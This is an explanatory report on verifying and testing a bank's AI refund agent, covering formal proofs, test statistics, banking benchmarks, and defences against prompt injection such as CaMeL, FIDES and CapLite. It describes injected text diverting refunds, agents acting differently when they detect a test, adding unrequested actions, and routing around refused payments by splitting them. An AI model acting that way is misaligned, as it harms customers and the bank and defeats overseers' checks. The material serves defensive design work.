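The weakness of model checking is the number of states it may have to cover. Metere, who proposes it for agents' skills, limits the search to sequences of at most eight tool calls, with up to ten kinds of declared action and one category for everything else. That gives 11^8, or about 210 million sequences, which a computer can search completely. With 22 calls, there would be about 8 × 10^22. Solvers can often avoid examining each sequence separately, but the search still needs a limit.

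A search limited to short sequences of calls can miss the errors that matter for a running total. Suppose the gate's list of recent payments has room for only 20 entries, and each new payment pushes out the oldest. If the agent pays £2,000 at a time, the list never adds up to more than £40,000, so the gate keeps allowing payments, and the 26th breaks the bank's £50,000 limit. A search of eight calls would not find this error. The proof by induction would fail immediately, because pushing an entry out of a full list lowers P even when no payment is 24 hours old. Engineers should therefore use a model checker while designing the gate, when it finds mistakes quickly and shows how they happen, and rely on induction to prove that the total never exceeds £50,000.

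## Measuring what cannot be proved about the model

If a bank has proved its rules and its gate correct, it knows that the refund agent cannot pay out more than £50,000 in 24 hours, but not how much of that money will go to customers who had no right to it. That depends on how often the model misreads a complaint or treats a false one as true. Nobody can yet derive this error rate from the model's design, so the bank has to estimate it from tests. Even if the model passes every test, the rate could still be higher than people tend to think.

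### What a proof about a neural network covers

A proof requires an exact description of a program and an exact statement of what the program must do. Engineers have both for the gate. Anyone who holds a copy of a language model also has an exact description of it. The model is a neural network, made of many small units called neurons. In a simple network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

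Engineers can prove things about such a network by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a network with two neurons, *a* and *b*, gives each payment a fraud score, where *x* is the amount in thousands of pounds:

```
a = max(0, 2x − 1)
b = max(0, x − 1)
score = a − b
```

The bank holds any payment that scores above 1, and it wants to prove that this includes every payment between £1,400 and £1,600. If *x* is between 1.4 and 1.6, then *a* is between 1.8 and 2.2, and *b* is between 0.4 and 0.6. The score is therefore at least 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, so the bank will hold every payment in the range.

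The method is conservative. For these amounts *a* − *b* is exactly *x*, so the real scores run only from 1.4 to 1.6, but the calculation gives 1.2 to 1.8 because it treats *a* and *b* as if they could vary independently. If the bank held only payments scoring above 1.3, the claim would still be true, but this method could not prove it. In a network with many layers, the ranges can widen at each layer until they are useless. More precise methods track how neurons depend on each other, but they need more computing.

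One property that researchers can prove in this way is local robustness, which means that every input within a small distance of a given input gets the same answer. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned online overview, puts the largest networks for such proofs at about a million neurons, in specialised cases, but that figure is only a rough guide. Better evidence comes from Steve Omohundro, who advocates formal proof for AI safety. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he agreed that the approach is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. When Dantas and colleagues selected studies for their survey in May 2026, they left out three on neural-network verification because none applied it to an agent's plans.

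Local robustness would not help the refund agent much anyway, because "Please refund the second payment" and "Please don't refund the second payment" are almost identical but call for different actions. The bank would want a property that holds for every possible message. A vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10^500 different messages of 100 pieces each, so a proof would have to cover them all without examining each one.

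Some such properties are at least easy to write down, such as "the model never requests more than £10,000". This is probably false, but the bank doesn't need it to be true because the gate enforces the limit.

The bank would like to prove that the model never requests an improper payment, but nobody can write that as a condition on the model's input and output. Suppose two customers send the same complaint, and the records of each show two identical mortgage collections. The bank owes one of them a refund. It has already refunded the other at a branch, but an employee forgot to record the refund. Because that refund is missing from the records, the model's input is the same in both cases apart from names and account numbers. The model therefore makes the same request for both customers, but only the first customer's payment is proper.

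### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

To prove that payments are proper, the bank would therefore need a formal description of the world as well as of its software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) calls for researchers to build such descriptions. The approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier produces a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm.

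Dalrymple and colleagues point out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that some AI systems may soon be just as critical. Above a certain level of risk or capability, they would require developers to show that a system is safe. Testing alone cannot show this, because nobody can try every input in every setting where people will use the system.

Ammann considers an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantial critiques. Dickson argued in 2024 that no adequate formal model of the world exists, so a proof would cover only a rough approximation of what the system does. Hatfield-Dodds used biology as an example in his talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the proposed models would need "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology" because scientists do not even know what all of human DNA is.

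Ammann answers that a world model can support a guarantee without being exact. It may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. In the fraud example, the range from 1.2 to 1.8 was too wide, but the true score was always inside it. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. Ammann also proposes monitoring the system in use and switching to a trusted backup if observations contradict the model.

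Omohundro proposes avoiding the hard prediction altogether. For machines that make DNA, he would have a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, and a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the machine would block everything else. The AI can compute its output by any method, but it has to supply a proof that the output meets the specification, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof.

In the comments on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be precise enough to be useful. He also argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This second argument seems too strong, because every guarantee depends on assumptions and monitoring can show when one of them fails. That is why a bank compares its gate's log with the payments that went out.

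His best point is that advocates have closed, well-understood domains in mind when they call guarantees feasible, but AI in general when they call guarantees necessary. Refunds under four limits are a closed domain. The gate's world model contains accounts, amounts, times, approvals and the few events that can change them. It leaves open whether the bank owes any particular refund, but this sound overapproximation still gives a useful bound of £50,000 in 24 hours. A model of which customers are telling the truth would be far harder to build. Another commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and for now the bank has no answer.

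Later work has made more progress on software than on modelling the world. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2025) reported that language models writing programs together with proofs of their correctness succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. This could make gates cheaper to build, but the proofs don't cover the model that wrote the code. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. In 2026 Dantas and colleagues still found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and tied to real meaning while leaving the agent able to do useful work.

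### What a clean test run shows

Without a proof, the bank can run the agent on test cases and count the improper requests. The bound of about 3/*n* for Cedar's random tests applies here too. If the model makes an improper request with probability *p* on each case, independently of the others, the bound is the *p* at which the chance of *n* clean cases falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
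p ≈ 3/n        (for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p)
```

At 2,000 payments a day, the bounds work out as follows:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a day |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 every ten days |
| 2,190,000 | 0.00014% | 1 a year |

If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, the bank would get 3,000 trials without a failure at most about 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the bank can't promise that based on this test. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, which for 3,000 trials is 0.16%, or three failures a day.

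Small decisions about testing can make these figures meaningless. Suppose the bank tries 20 versions of the agent's instructions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and plans to keep one that gets through 3,000 trials without a failure. There is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The bank should therefore test the final version on cases it has not used before. It must also check that trials with no recorded failure actually succeeded. When preparing their benchmark, Yin and colleagues dropped 35 tasks from one source because its checking program counted skipped tests as passes. Similarly, the bank should not count a simulated refund that timed out as a success.

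### When real requests differ from the tests

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble the requests the agent will get in use. The easiest way to break independence is to repeat cases. If the bank runs 100 complaints 30 times each, it has 3,000 trials but only 100 situations. A model that always mishandles one kind of complaint will pass every trial of the others, so the test will miss the problem if that kind is not among the 100. The bound on the share of situations the model mishandles is closer to 3/100, or 60 failures a day.

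A sample of ordinary complaints does not measure how often the model will fail under attack, because attackers choose their requests. Suppose one message in a million would get the model to pay a refund that the bank does not owe. Ordinary customers would send such a message about once in 500 days, and 3,000 tests would almost certainly miss it. But a fraudster who finds one can send it every day and share it with others. The failure rate then depends on how hard such messages are to find, so the bank needs separate tests in which people and programs look for them.

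Tests also apply only to the version tested, so if the bank or its supplier replaces the model, the bank has no trials of the new one. Changes to the surrounding software can also affect results. Yin and colleagues ran the same models in different agent frameworks and scored the checking programs the models wrote on a scale where 100 is perfect. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 15.0 points when it moved from the common framework to its maker's own, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 26.6. Some reasoning settings also differed, so the framework may not explain all of the change. A bank should still repeat its tests when either the model or the framework changes.

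The agent may also behave differently because it is in a test. Simulated customers may write more neatly than real ones, and test accounts may have round balances. If the model's output depends on any such clue, the trials measure only how it behaves when the clue is present. Three million trials without a failure would then be compatible with any failure rate in real use. Banks can reduce this problem by running the agent on copies of real complaints and recording the payments it requests without making them, but they cannot be certain they have removed every clue.

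### How agents perform on banking tasks

τ-Banking is the closest public test to the refund agent's work. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, added it in March 2026 to τ-bench, a family of tests in which an agent serves a simulated customer. It has 97 tasks at an invented financial company. The agent starts without the company's rules and has to find them in 698 documents, which also describe 51 tools that it can use only once it has found them. An average task takes 9.5 tool calls. In one example, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules and her recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. The agent succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one, as *Learning on the Job* (2026) explains.

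In March, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. When Shi and colleagues gave the models the right documents at the start, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so the models had trouble both finding the rules and applying them. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from the company behind the benchmark, reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5. By the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The top score had doubled in nine months, though some of the rise may come from changes to the benchmark and to the testers' search tools.

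Failures in these results also cluster strongly by task. Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 completed 20.6% of the tasks in all four of its attempts. If every task were equally hard, the figure would be 0.374^4, or about 2%. The model evidently gets some tasks right almost every time and others almost never, so a bank learns more from testing a new task than from repeating an old one. Even a perfect score on all 97 tasks would only put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate.

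A failed task does not necessarily involve an improper payment, since the agent may have left out a step or recommended the wrong account. But Sierra also found that many models complete the right actions and then add others that nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. A refund agent that did this could pay out money no customer had asked for, and the gate would allow the payment if it was within the limits.

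The refund agent has a narrower job than the agents in τ-Banking, and its bank can give it the rules directly, so it may do much better. Leading models often score above 80% on τ-bench's older tasks for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. A bank that handles 2,000 payments a day and wants fewer than two failures among them needs a success rate above 99.9%.

Tests of other financial work had similar results. On 19 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, a test of financial analysts' research tasks, with 69.5%. In another test, of models now several generations old, bankers from firms such as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan judged agents' spreadsheets, presentations and reports. According to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, they would have accepted 16% of GPT-5.4's work as a useful starting point,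 but found none of any model's work ready to send to a client.

### Checking an agent's answers with FinVerify

A bank can also check each of an agent's answers before anyone relies on it. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agents that answer questions about company accounts. The system addresses whether the agent has its facts right, which the refund agent's gate does not check, but it does not handle payments.

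A language model classified 190 wrong answers from a public dataset by the earliest mistake in each. In 145 cases the evidence was missing, was wrong or did not support the answer. Only two were errors of arithmetic or accounting, so repeating the agent's calculations would have caught very few. One agent looked up the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States fell by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%.

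In its standard form, FinVerify works in five steps:

1. A language model lists the figures behind the answer. For each, it copies a passage from the evidence and notes the period, unit and company.
2. An ordinary program discards any passage that does not appear in the evidence or does not contain the figure.
3. Fixed rules decide which checks apply. The checks cover dates, sources, whether the figures are comparable, accounting and the definitions of financial terms.
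4. Programs run these checks. Where an official formula exists, the SMT solver Z3 can test whether the figures, the formula and the answer are consistent.
5. FinVerify accepts the answer if every applicable check passes and rejects it if a check proves an error. Otherwise it abstains.

One answer gave Texas Instruments' current assets as $8,946 million, omitting $4,804 million of inventory. The four figures it used were all in the evidence and added up correctly, but the company's filing defines the total as the sum of five items. Z3 found that the answer contradicted this formula, and FinVerify rejected it.

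Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with two alternatives, a language model acting as a judge and no check. The main test used 357 answers, 167 of them correct. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

| Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | No decision | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 167 | 190 | 0 | 0 | 46.8% |
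| Language-model judge | 155 | 120 | 12 | 1 | 56.4% |
| FinVerify | 69 | 21 | 65 | 67 | 76.7% |

FinVerify reached a decision on 81.2% of the answers and accepted far fewer wrong ones than the judge did. But it accepted fewer than half of the correct ones, and almost a quarter of the answers it accepted were wrong. The comparison also favours FinVerify, because it had tables from the companies' filings that the judge did not have, and because Guan and colleagues tested it on the same 190 wrong answers they had used to derive its checks.

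The results were much better on 600 questions about figures that companies had filed in machine-readable form with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. FinVerify made 596 decisions and accepted only one wrong answer, but it had few chances to make that mistake because only 96 answers were wrong. It rejected 94 of those and abstained on the other one. One failure in 96 trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 5%, so FinVerify might still accept as many as one wrong answer in twenty.

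FinVerify uses an SMT solver, as the proofs about the gate do, but its acceptance of an answer is evidence that the answer is correct, not a guarantee. The solver checks only the figures and labels it receives, and a language model supplies many of them. If that model labels a 2024 figure as 2025, the passage is still genuine and still contains the number, and a check that depends on the year may pass. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They intend FinVerify as an aid to human reviewers.

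A program can check some of the refund agent's facts without a language model. To find out whether the bank collected the same mortgage payment twice, it can search the bank's records for two collections with the same date, amount and reference. The bank can make such a match a fifth condition in the rule set for these refunds, and then prove that the gate enforces it. A model can judge whether a branch employee gave a customer misleading advice about a fee by comparing the customer's letter with the file, but the bank can only measure how often the model is right.

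## Protecting the agent from instructions hidden in what it reads

The letters and files that the agent reads may contain text written to mislead it. Suppose a customer reports that the bank collected her £1,500 mortgage payment twice, and attaches a document from her mortgage broker. The broker has added text to the document that is meant for the agent. The agent treats that text as an instruction and requests the refund for a different customer, the broker's accomplice.

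A gate that checked only amounts would allow both this payment and the proper refund. The two have the same amount and lead to the same total, so no rule based only on those two numbers can allow one and block the other. A lower limit would reduce the loss, but it would also block the proper refund.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as text and, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains, has no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. The attacker doesn't need access to the bank's systems, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. Letters and attachments are the obvious routes, but the bank's own records also contain text from outsiders, because the sender of a payment writes its reference.

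Newer models resist injected instructions better than older ones, but they still follow some. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a large test in which all 13 frontier models complied with some of them, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across 272,000 attacks. Even the lowest rate offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 139 attempts at 0.5%, and within eight at 8.5%.

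The refund agent's four limits still hold during such an attack, but the attacker can try to get the money those limits allow the agent to pay.

### Checking the payee and the purpose

The limit on accounts stops the broker only if the gate does not rely on the tool call to identify the customer. If the tool call named both the customer and the account, the accomplice's account would match the accomplice's record, and the payment would go through. The refund agent's gate takes the customer number from the case record, so it compares the requested account with the complaining customer's account and refuses the payment. The case number has to come from the bank's own queue, because otherwise the hidden text could send the agent to a case that the accomplice had opened.

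A refund to the right customer can still be unjustified, since she may have planted the text herself. The duplicate search suggested earlier as a fifth condition can catch this if each request includes the transaction it refunds. The gate also has to check that the transaction belongs to this customer and that nobody has already refunded it.

| What the gate checks | What it refuses | What still passes |
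|---|---|---|
| amounts only | payments above the limits | a diverted refund of £1,500 |
| account on file for the customer the agent names | payments to an account not on that customer's file | a refund to the accomplice |
| account on file for the customer in the case record | refunds to anyone else | an undeserved refund to the complaining customer |
| all of this, and an unrefunded duplicate in her records | refunds for duplicates that never happened | nothing undeserved, if the records are right |

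The last check works only for refunds that the records can justify. For a complaint about misleading advice, the agent still has to rely on documents.

Restricting payees can block legitimate payments. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a list of known payees on simulated banking tasks, with 20 cases per condition. Both models resisted the attack without the list, so it had no attacks to prevent. The list blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%. The refund agent should largely avoid this problem because the customers it pays already have an account on file.

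### CaMeL plans before it reads

For cases that depend on documents, engineers can also restrict how the agent uses what it reads. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any untrusted document.
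2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, the interpreter gives the document to a second model. This model has no tools and only returns a value, such as a date.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, policy functions inspect the call, its arguments and their labels, then allow or refuse it.

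CaMeL assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy. The refund agent's customer may not be, so the bank has to supply the trusted request itself, for example "Process case 4417 as a duplicate collection". The planning model might then write this program:

```
case    = open_case(4417)                      # bank's record
letter  = read_letter(case)                    # outsider's text
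date    = ask_reader(letter, "disputed date")  # from the letter
dup     = find_duplicate(case.customer, date)  # record chosen by that date
account = account_on_file(case.customer)       # bank's record
if dup exists:
    pay(case.customer, account, dup.amount)
```

The broker's text reaches only the second model, which can return nothing but a date. The text cannot add a payment to the program, and it cannot change which account the program fetches, because the line that fetches the account does not use the letter. At worst the date is wrong, and the program finds no duplicate or a different one belonging to the same customer.

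The labels can make the rule stricter. Nikolaou and colleagues give a policy for payments that, in the notation used for the refund agent's limits, reads:

```
always [ pay → payee is not tainted and amount is not tainted ]
```

A value is "tainted" if it depends on untrusted text. This policy would refuse the payment in the program above. The amount is in the bank's records, but the program used the date from the letter to choose the record, and a derived value takes the least trusted label among its sources. The engineers can fix this by having the program search for every unrefunded duplicate under the customer's number, without the date. Every detail of the payment then comes from the bank's records, so the policy allows it.

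CaMeL guarantees that text written by outsiders cannot change the program or supply any argument that a policy reserves for trusted values. The guarantee depends on correct labels and policies. If the bank labelled whole transaction records as trusted, it would also be trusting the payment references that outsiders wrote. The earlier check on who can write each fact therefore has to cover individual fields.

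The guarantee doesn't ensure that the second model's answers are true. A planted instruction can still lead it to return a false date or a misleading summary, which an employee might rely on. The planning model can also misinterpret the trusted request and write the wrong program, even without an attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes another risk, in which injected text starts in a database and crosses from one agent to another. If the refund agent sends a fraud agent a summary without its labels, the fraud agent has no way to detect that an outsider influenced the summary.

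CaMeL's policies also apply to one call at a time, as it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a model checker that examines the whole program before any tool runs. It can confirm, for example, that every path through a plan ends by closing the case. A gate could not check this, but the model checker can because the plan already exists. The check does not show that the closing step will succeed. It also treats the number of times a loop repeats as unknown, so it rejects some safe plans.

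### FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent choose its next step after each result instead of writing the whole program first. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything that combines trusted and untrusted data is labelled untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

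The main policy allows an action with real consequences only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. A stricter version also requires the action's arguments to come from trusted data. If the refund agent were built as an ordinary agent, the main policy would stop nearly all its work. Once the agent had read the customer's letter, its whole conversation would count as untrusted, and the policy would block every later payment.

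FIDES avoids this by storing the letter in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, or have a second model without tools answer a question about it. If the next step depends on what the letter contains, the planner can restrict the answer to yes or no, for a question such as "Does the customer report a duplicate collection?" A policy may then let the agent act on the answer, because an attacker can change a "no" to a "yes" but cannot supply an account number. For the refund agent, a false "yes" would only start a search for duplicates that don't exist. Costa and colleagues did not include restricted answers in their evaluation, so their results do not show how well this restriction works.

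FIDES also controls where an agent may send confidential data, but it doesn't stop the agent's actions from revealing that data indirectly. Suppose an agent writes to a merchant only if a customer's balance is negative. Even if the letter doesn't mention the balance, the merchant can infer from receiving it that the balance is negative. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent such leaks because doing so would rule out most outgoing messages once the agent had read anything confidential.

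FIDES suits work whose steps are hard to predict. The refund agent handles only a few kinds of complaint, so CaMeL's fixed programs are a better fit. The bank's engineers could even write one program for each kind of refund, so no model would have to plan.

### What the defences cost on banking tasks

AgentDojo, the usual test for these designs, includes a simulated bank with 11 tools, 16 customer tasks and nine attacker goals. One task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker goal is to send money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 cases. A program checks the final state of the accounts in each case, because injected text could also mislead a language model used to grade the results.

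Costa and colleagues ran the banking tasks with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The completion rates are for runs without an attack.

| Agent | Policies | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | off | 98.8% | 48 |
| Ordinary | on | 37.5% | 0 |
| FIDES | off | 65.0% | 7 |
| FIDES | on | 52.5% | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack in both agents, but FIDES completed more tasks under them. It still fails some tasks, largely because of what they require. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the right action depends on data the agent has to read first. Many of these involve reading a file and following its instructions, and the policies block the resulting payments. Costa and colleagues consider these refusals correct, since an attacker could have written the file. The refund agent can get the payee and amount from records instead, so the policies would probably block fewer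 of its tasks.

The choice of policy also greatly affects how many tasks the agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced two policies with FORGE, the Datalog system described earlier. On AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, the agent completed 33.2% of tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from. Attack rates were below 1% under both, even though AgentDojo's count includes some attempts that FORGE blocked.

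A bank can recover some of the lost work by sending blocked calls to an employee. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) extends FIDES with a planner that takes the policies into account when choosing its steps. With one model, the planner needed up to 2.9 times less human involvement than an ordinary agent.

The newest figures for CaMeL are from November 2026. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and averaged the results over AgentDojo's four environments, including the bank. They also tested their own design, CapLite.

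| Agent | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks in 13,935 runs | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

Tokens are the word pieces that a model reads and writes, so the number used indicates the running cost. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, and 17 of the 20 that succeeded were against a single small model. But when there was no attack, it completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent.

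Many of the lost tasks failed because the models were weak at programming. One model failed to write an executable program in 68% of its runs. Gemma-4-12B, which wrote programs more reliably, completed 55.5% of tasks under attack with CaMeL and 63.4% without it. Costa and colleagues saw a similar effect with FIDES. With the stronger model o1 and the policies switched off, FIDES came within 6.3% of the ordinary agent across all environments. A bank using a current frontier model would therefore probably lose fewer tasks than the averages suggest, but neither study measured this.

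CapLite is especially relevant to payments because no model writes its rules. The planner commits to every action that changes something before the agent reads any untrusted data. Ordinary code then allows an action only if its recipient, amount and account appear exactly in the trusted request, or if the user confirms them. Xu and colleagues removed these protections one at a time in 7,432 attacked runs. 106 attacks succeeded without the check on values, and 53 succeeded when the planner could add actions after reading untrusted data. The refund agent needs both protections, and its bank can write the customer, account and duplicate payment into the request before the agent starts.

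None of these designs fully controls what the agent writes. CapLite leaves the text of messages unrestricted, so a planted instruction could still lead the agent to include a false statement in a letter to the customer. The bank could use fixed templates for letters that promise money or ask the customer to do something.

The attack counts also need some caution. AgentDojo's standard attacks are public, and the two models in *aiAuthZ* resisted one of them with no defence. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that a defence can easily stop one particular attack and still be weak, so testers have to design attacks against the defence itself. Xu and colleagues tried two such attacks on CapLite, and neither succeeded. For a bank, the reasoning about which values can reach a payment is still better evidence than a count of zero successful attacks.

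### What a signed mandate proves

A bank can track labels in its own agent, but not in an agent that a customer runs on her phone. The customer's agent therefore has to provide evidence that she authorised the payment. Google's AP2 payment protocol supplies this evidence as signed mandates. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 firms supported its launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and Revolut.

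AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods. A payment mandate shows the provider of the payment credential, which could be the customer's bank, that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a digest of the merchant's signed offer, so the agent cannot use them for a different basket. The customer signs on a screen that no language model controls.

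If the user is present, she signs the final purchase. Otherwise she signs an "open" mandate that sets constraints, and the agent later uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for a specific purchase. Suppose she asks for a refundable hotel room in York for less than £200. Her agent drafts an open mandate that includes the city and the price limit but not the refund condition, and she signs it. The agent then books a non-refundable room for £190, which the mandate allows.

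Every check succeeds. The signature shows that someone with her credential approved this text, and that nobody has altered it since. The mandate has not expired, the agent used the right key, and £190 is below £200. But the agent left out the word "refundable" when it drafted the mandate, so the verifiers have nothing to compare with the hotel's cancellation terms. The booking went through four stages:

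what she wanted → what the agent understood → the mandate → the purchase

The signature and the constraints secure only the last step. AP2 does not cover how the agent determines what the user wants. A verifier can compare a purchase only with the mandate, so AP2's specification goes too far in claiming that constraints let the verifier confirm that the purchase matches the user's intent. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, requires verifiers to enforce the constraints but does not assume that the constraints express what the user meant.

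Prompt injection can exploit the same gap. Text on a hotel's website might lead the agent to draft constraints that only that hotel meets. The customer can refuse to sign if she notices. If she disputes the booking later, the mandates and receipts will show what she approved, which helps the merchant more than it helps her.

Under AP2, the agent also should not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. Since the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, a bank that supplies the payment credential should keep its own record of used mandates, as the refund agent's gate does with approvals.

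Mao and colleagues looked for failures of this kind in their April 2026 review of security in agentic commerce. They divided an agent system into layers, such as reasoning, tools, custody of money and settlement. For each pair, they asked whether a compromise in one layer could cause harm in the other while bypassing the other's defences. They found 12 such routes, but call some speculative because they lack direct evidence. The manipulated hotel booking follows the same pattern, since a fault in the agent's reasoning causes a harmful payment that passes every payment check.

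The review focuses on agents that carry out many types of transaction with little or no supervision. The refund agent belongs to a more restricted level, where agents carry out approved types of transaction within strict limits and people handle exceptions. This makes its purpose easier to check.

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), proposes keeping the forming of intent separate from authorisation and settlement, with fixed rules for the last two. The refund agent's gate follows this principle. But the separation does not correct a mistake made while forming the intent, because a misunderstood request can still become a valid payment order. To catch such a mistake, the bank needs a separate record of what the payment is for. It has one for a duplicate mortgage collection, but nothing shows it that a customer wanted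 a refundable room, so she has to notice before she signs that this requirement is missing.

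## Handling refused actions and measuring what they cost

When the gate refuses a payment, the customer's case is still open. Suppose the refund agent requests the £1,500 owed for a duplicate mortgage collection but gets one digit of the account number wrong. The gate correctly refuses the payment, but the bank still owes the customer the money. If the gate reports only that the payment did not go out, the agent may repeat the request, give up or try something else. The bank has to decide in advance whether to end the attempt, tell the agent which rule failed, propose a corrected request, or pass the case to an employee.

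### Choosing a response

The right response to a refusal depends on what was wrong with the request. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on customer-service tasks and sorted 1,613 refusals by what would have fixed each one. The last column below lists possible responses for a bank, which are not part of their results.

| What would have fixed the call | Refusals | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
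| Another of the agent's tools | 534 | name the failed rule |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | name the failed rule and the missing step |
| Different values in the call | 252 | propose a corrected request |
| The customer's approval | 185 | ask the customer |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 | stop |
| Nothing, because the rules forbid the action | 153 | stop, or pass a disputed case to an employee |

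Stopping after a refusal is the safest response for the bank's money, because the agent gets no chance to look for a way around the rule. It suits the 21% of refusals that nothing could have fixed. But if the agent always stops, one wrong digit prevents a customer from getting her refund.

Telling the agent which rule its request broke lets it correct the mistake, but also reveals the limit. An agent that learns that payments above £2,000 need approval could split a £3,000 refund into two payments of £1,500. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests and found that it carried on with another approach. The refund agent's gate should therefore add up all payments in a case before applying the £2,000 threshold. The agent also should not repeat the explanation to the customer, since a fraudster could use it to keep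 claims just below the threshold.

An explanation of a refusal is more useful if it includes the next step. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that returns the failed rule together with either the missing step or corrected values from an SMT solver. For up to a set number of calls, the guard also blocks the agent from declaring a task finished while a duty remains open. No gate can force the refund agent to pay, but this one could stop it from closing a case without paying.

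Anand and colleagues gave an agent five attempts at each of 51 simulated banking tasks and measured the share of tasks in which it succeeded every time. With the guard's advice, this share rose from 37% to 80% for the model Qwen3 and from 82% to 90% for the stronger Qwen3.6. In other tests, agents often repeated blocked calls when their guards gave no such advice. Anand and colleagues' guard needs a language model to interpret requests and tool results, and they do not consider it suitable for conversations with people.

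A program can also correct the request. LeanGuard's repair search tries a short list of edits and returns one only with a proof that the rules permit the edited request. It found repairs for 88 of the 252 requests refused because of wrong values, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of these, the repair redirected a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran the search after the tests had finished, so no agent received a repair and the tests don't show how much repairs would help. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that many of the repairs were right, though the 22 tasks may also have been easier.

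The proof shows only that the rules permit the corrected payment, which may still be wrong. With £49,000 already paid out, a program could cut a £1,800 refund to £1,000, which fits the £50,000 limit but leaves the customer £800 short. It would be better to tell the agent when enough earlier payments will have dropped out of the total for the full refund to fit. A bank can safely let a program correct the account number, because the customer's record contains only one right value, but it can't safely let the program correct the amount. The bank should still log the original request, since a wrong account number may be a sign of prompt injection.

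*Environment Steering* (2026) describes a middle course, in which the system tells the agent which records must supply the values. The agent writes a new request that draws on those records, and a program checks both the values and their source.

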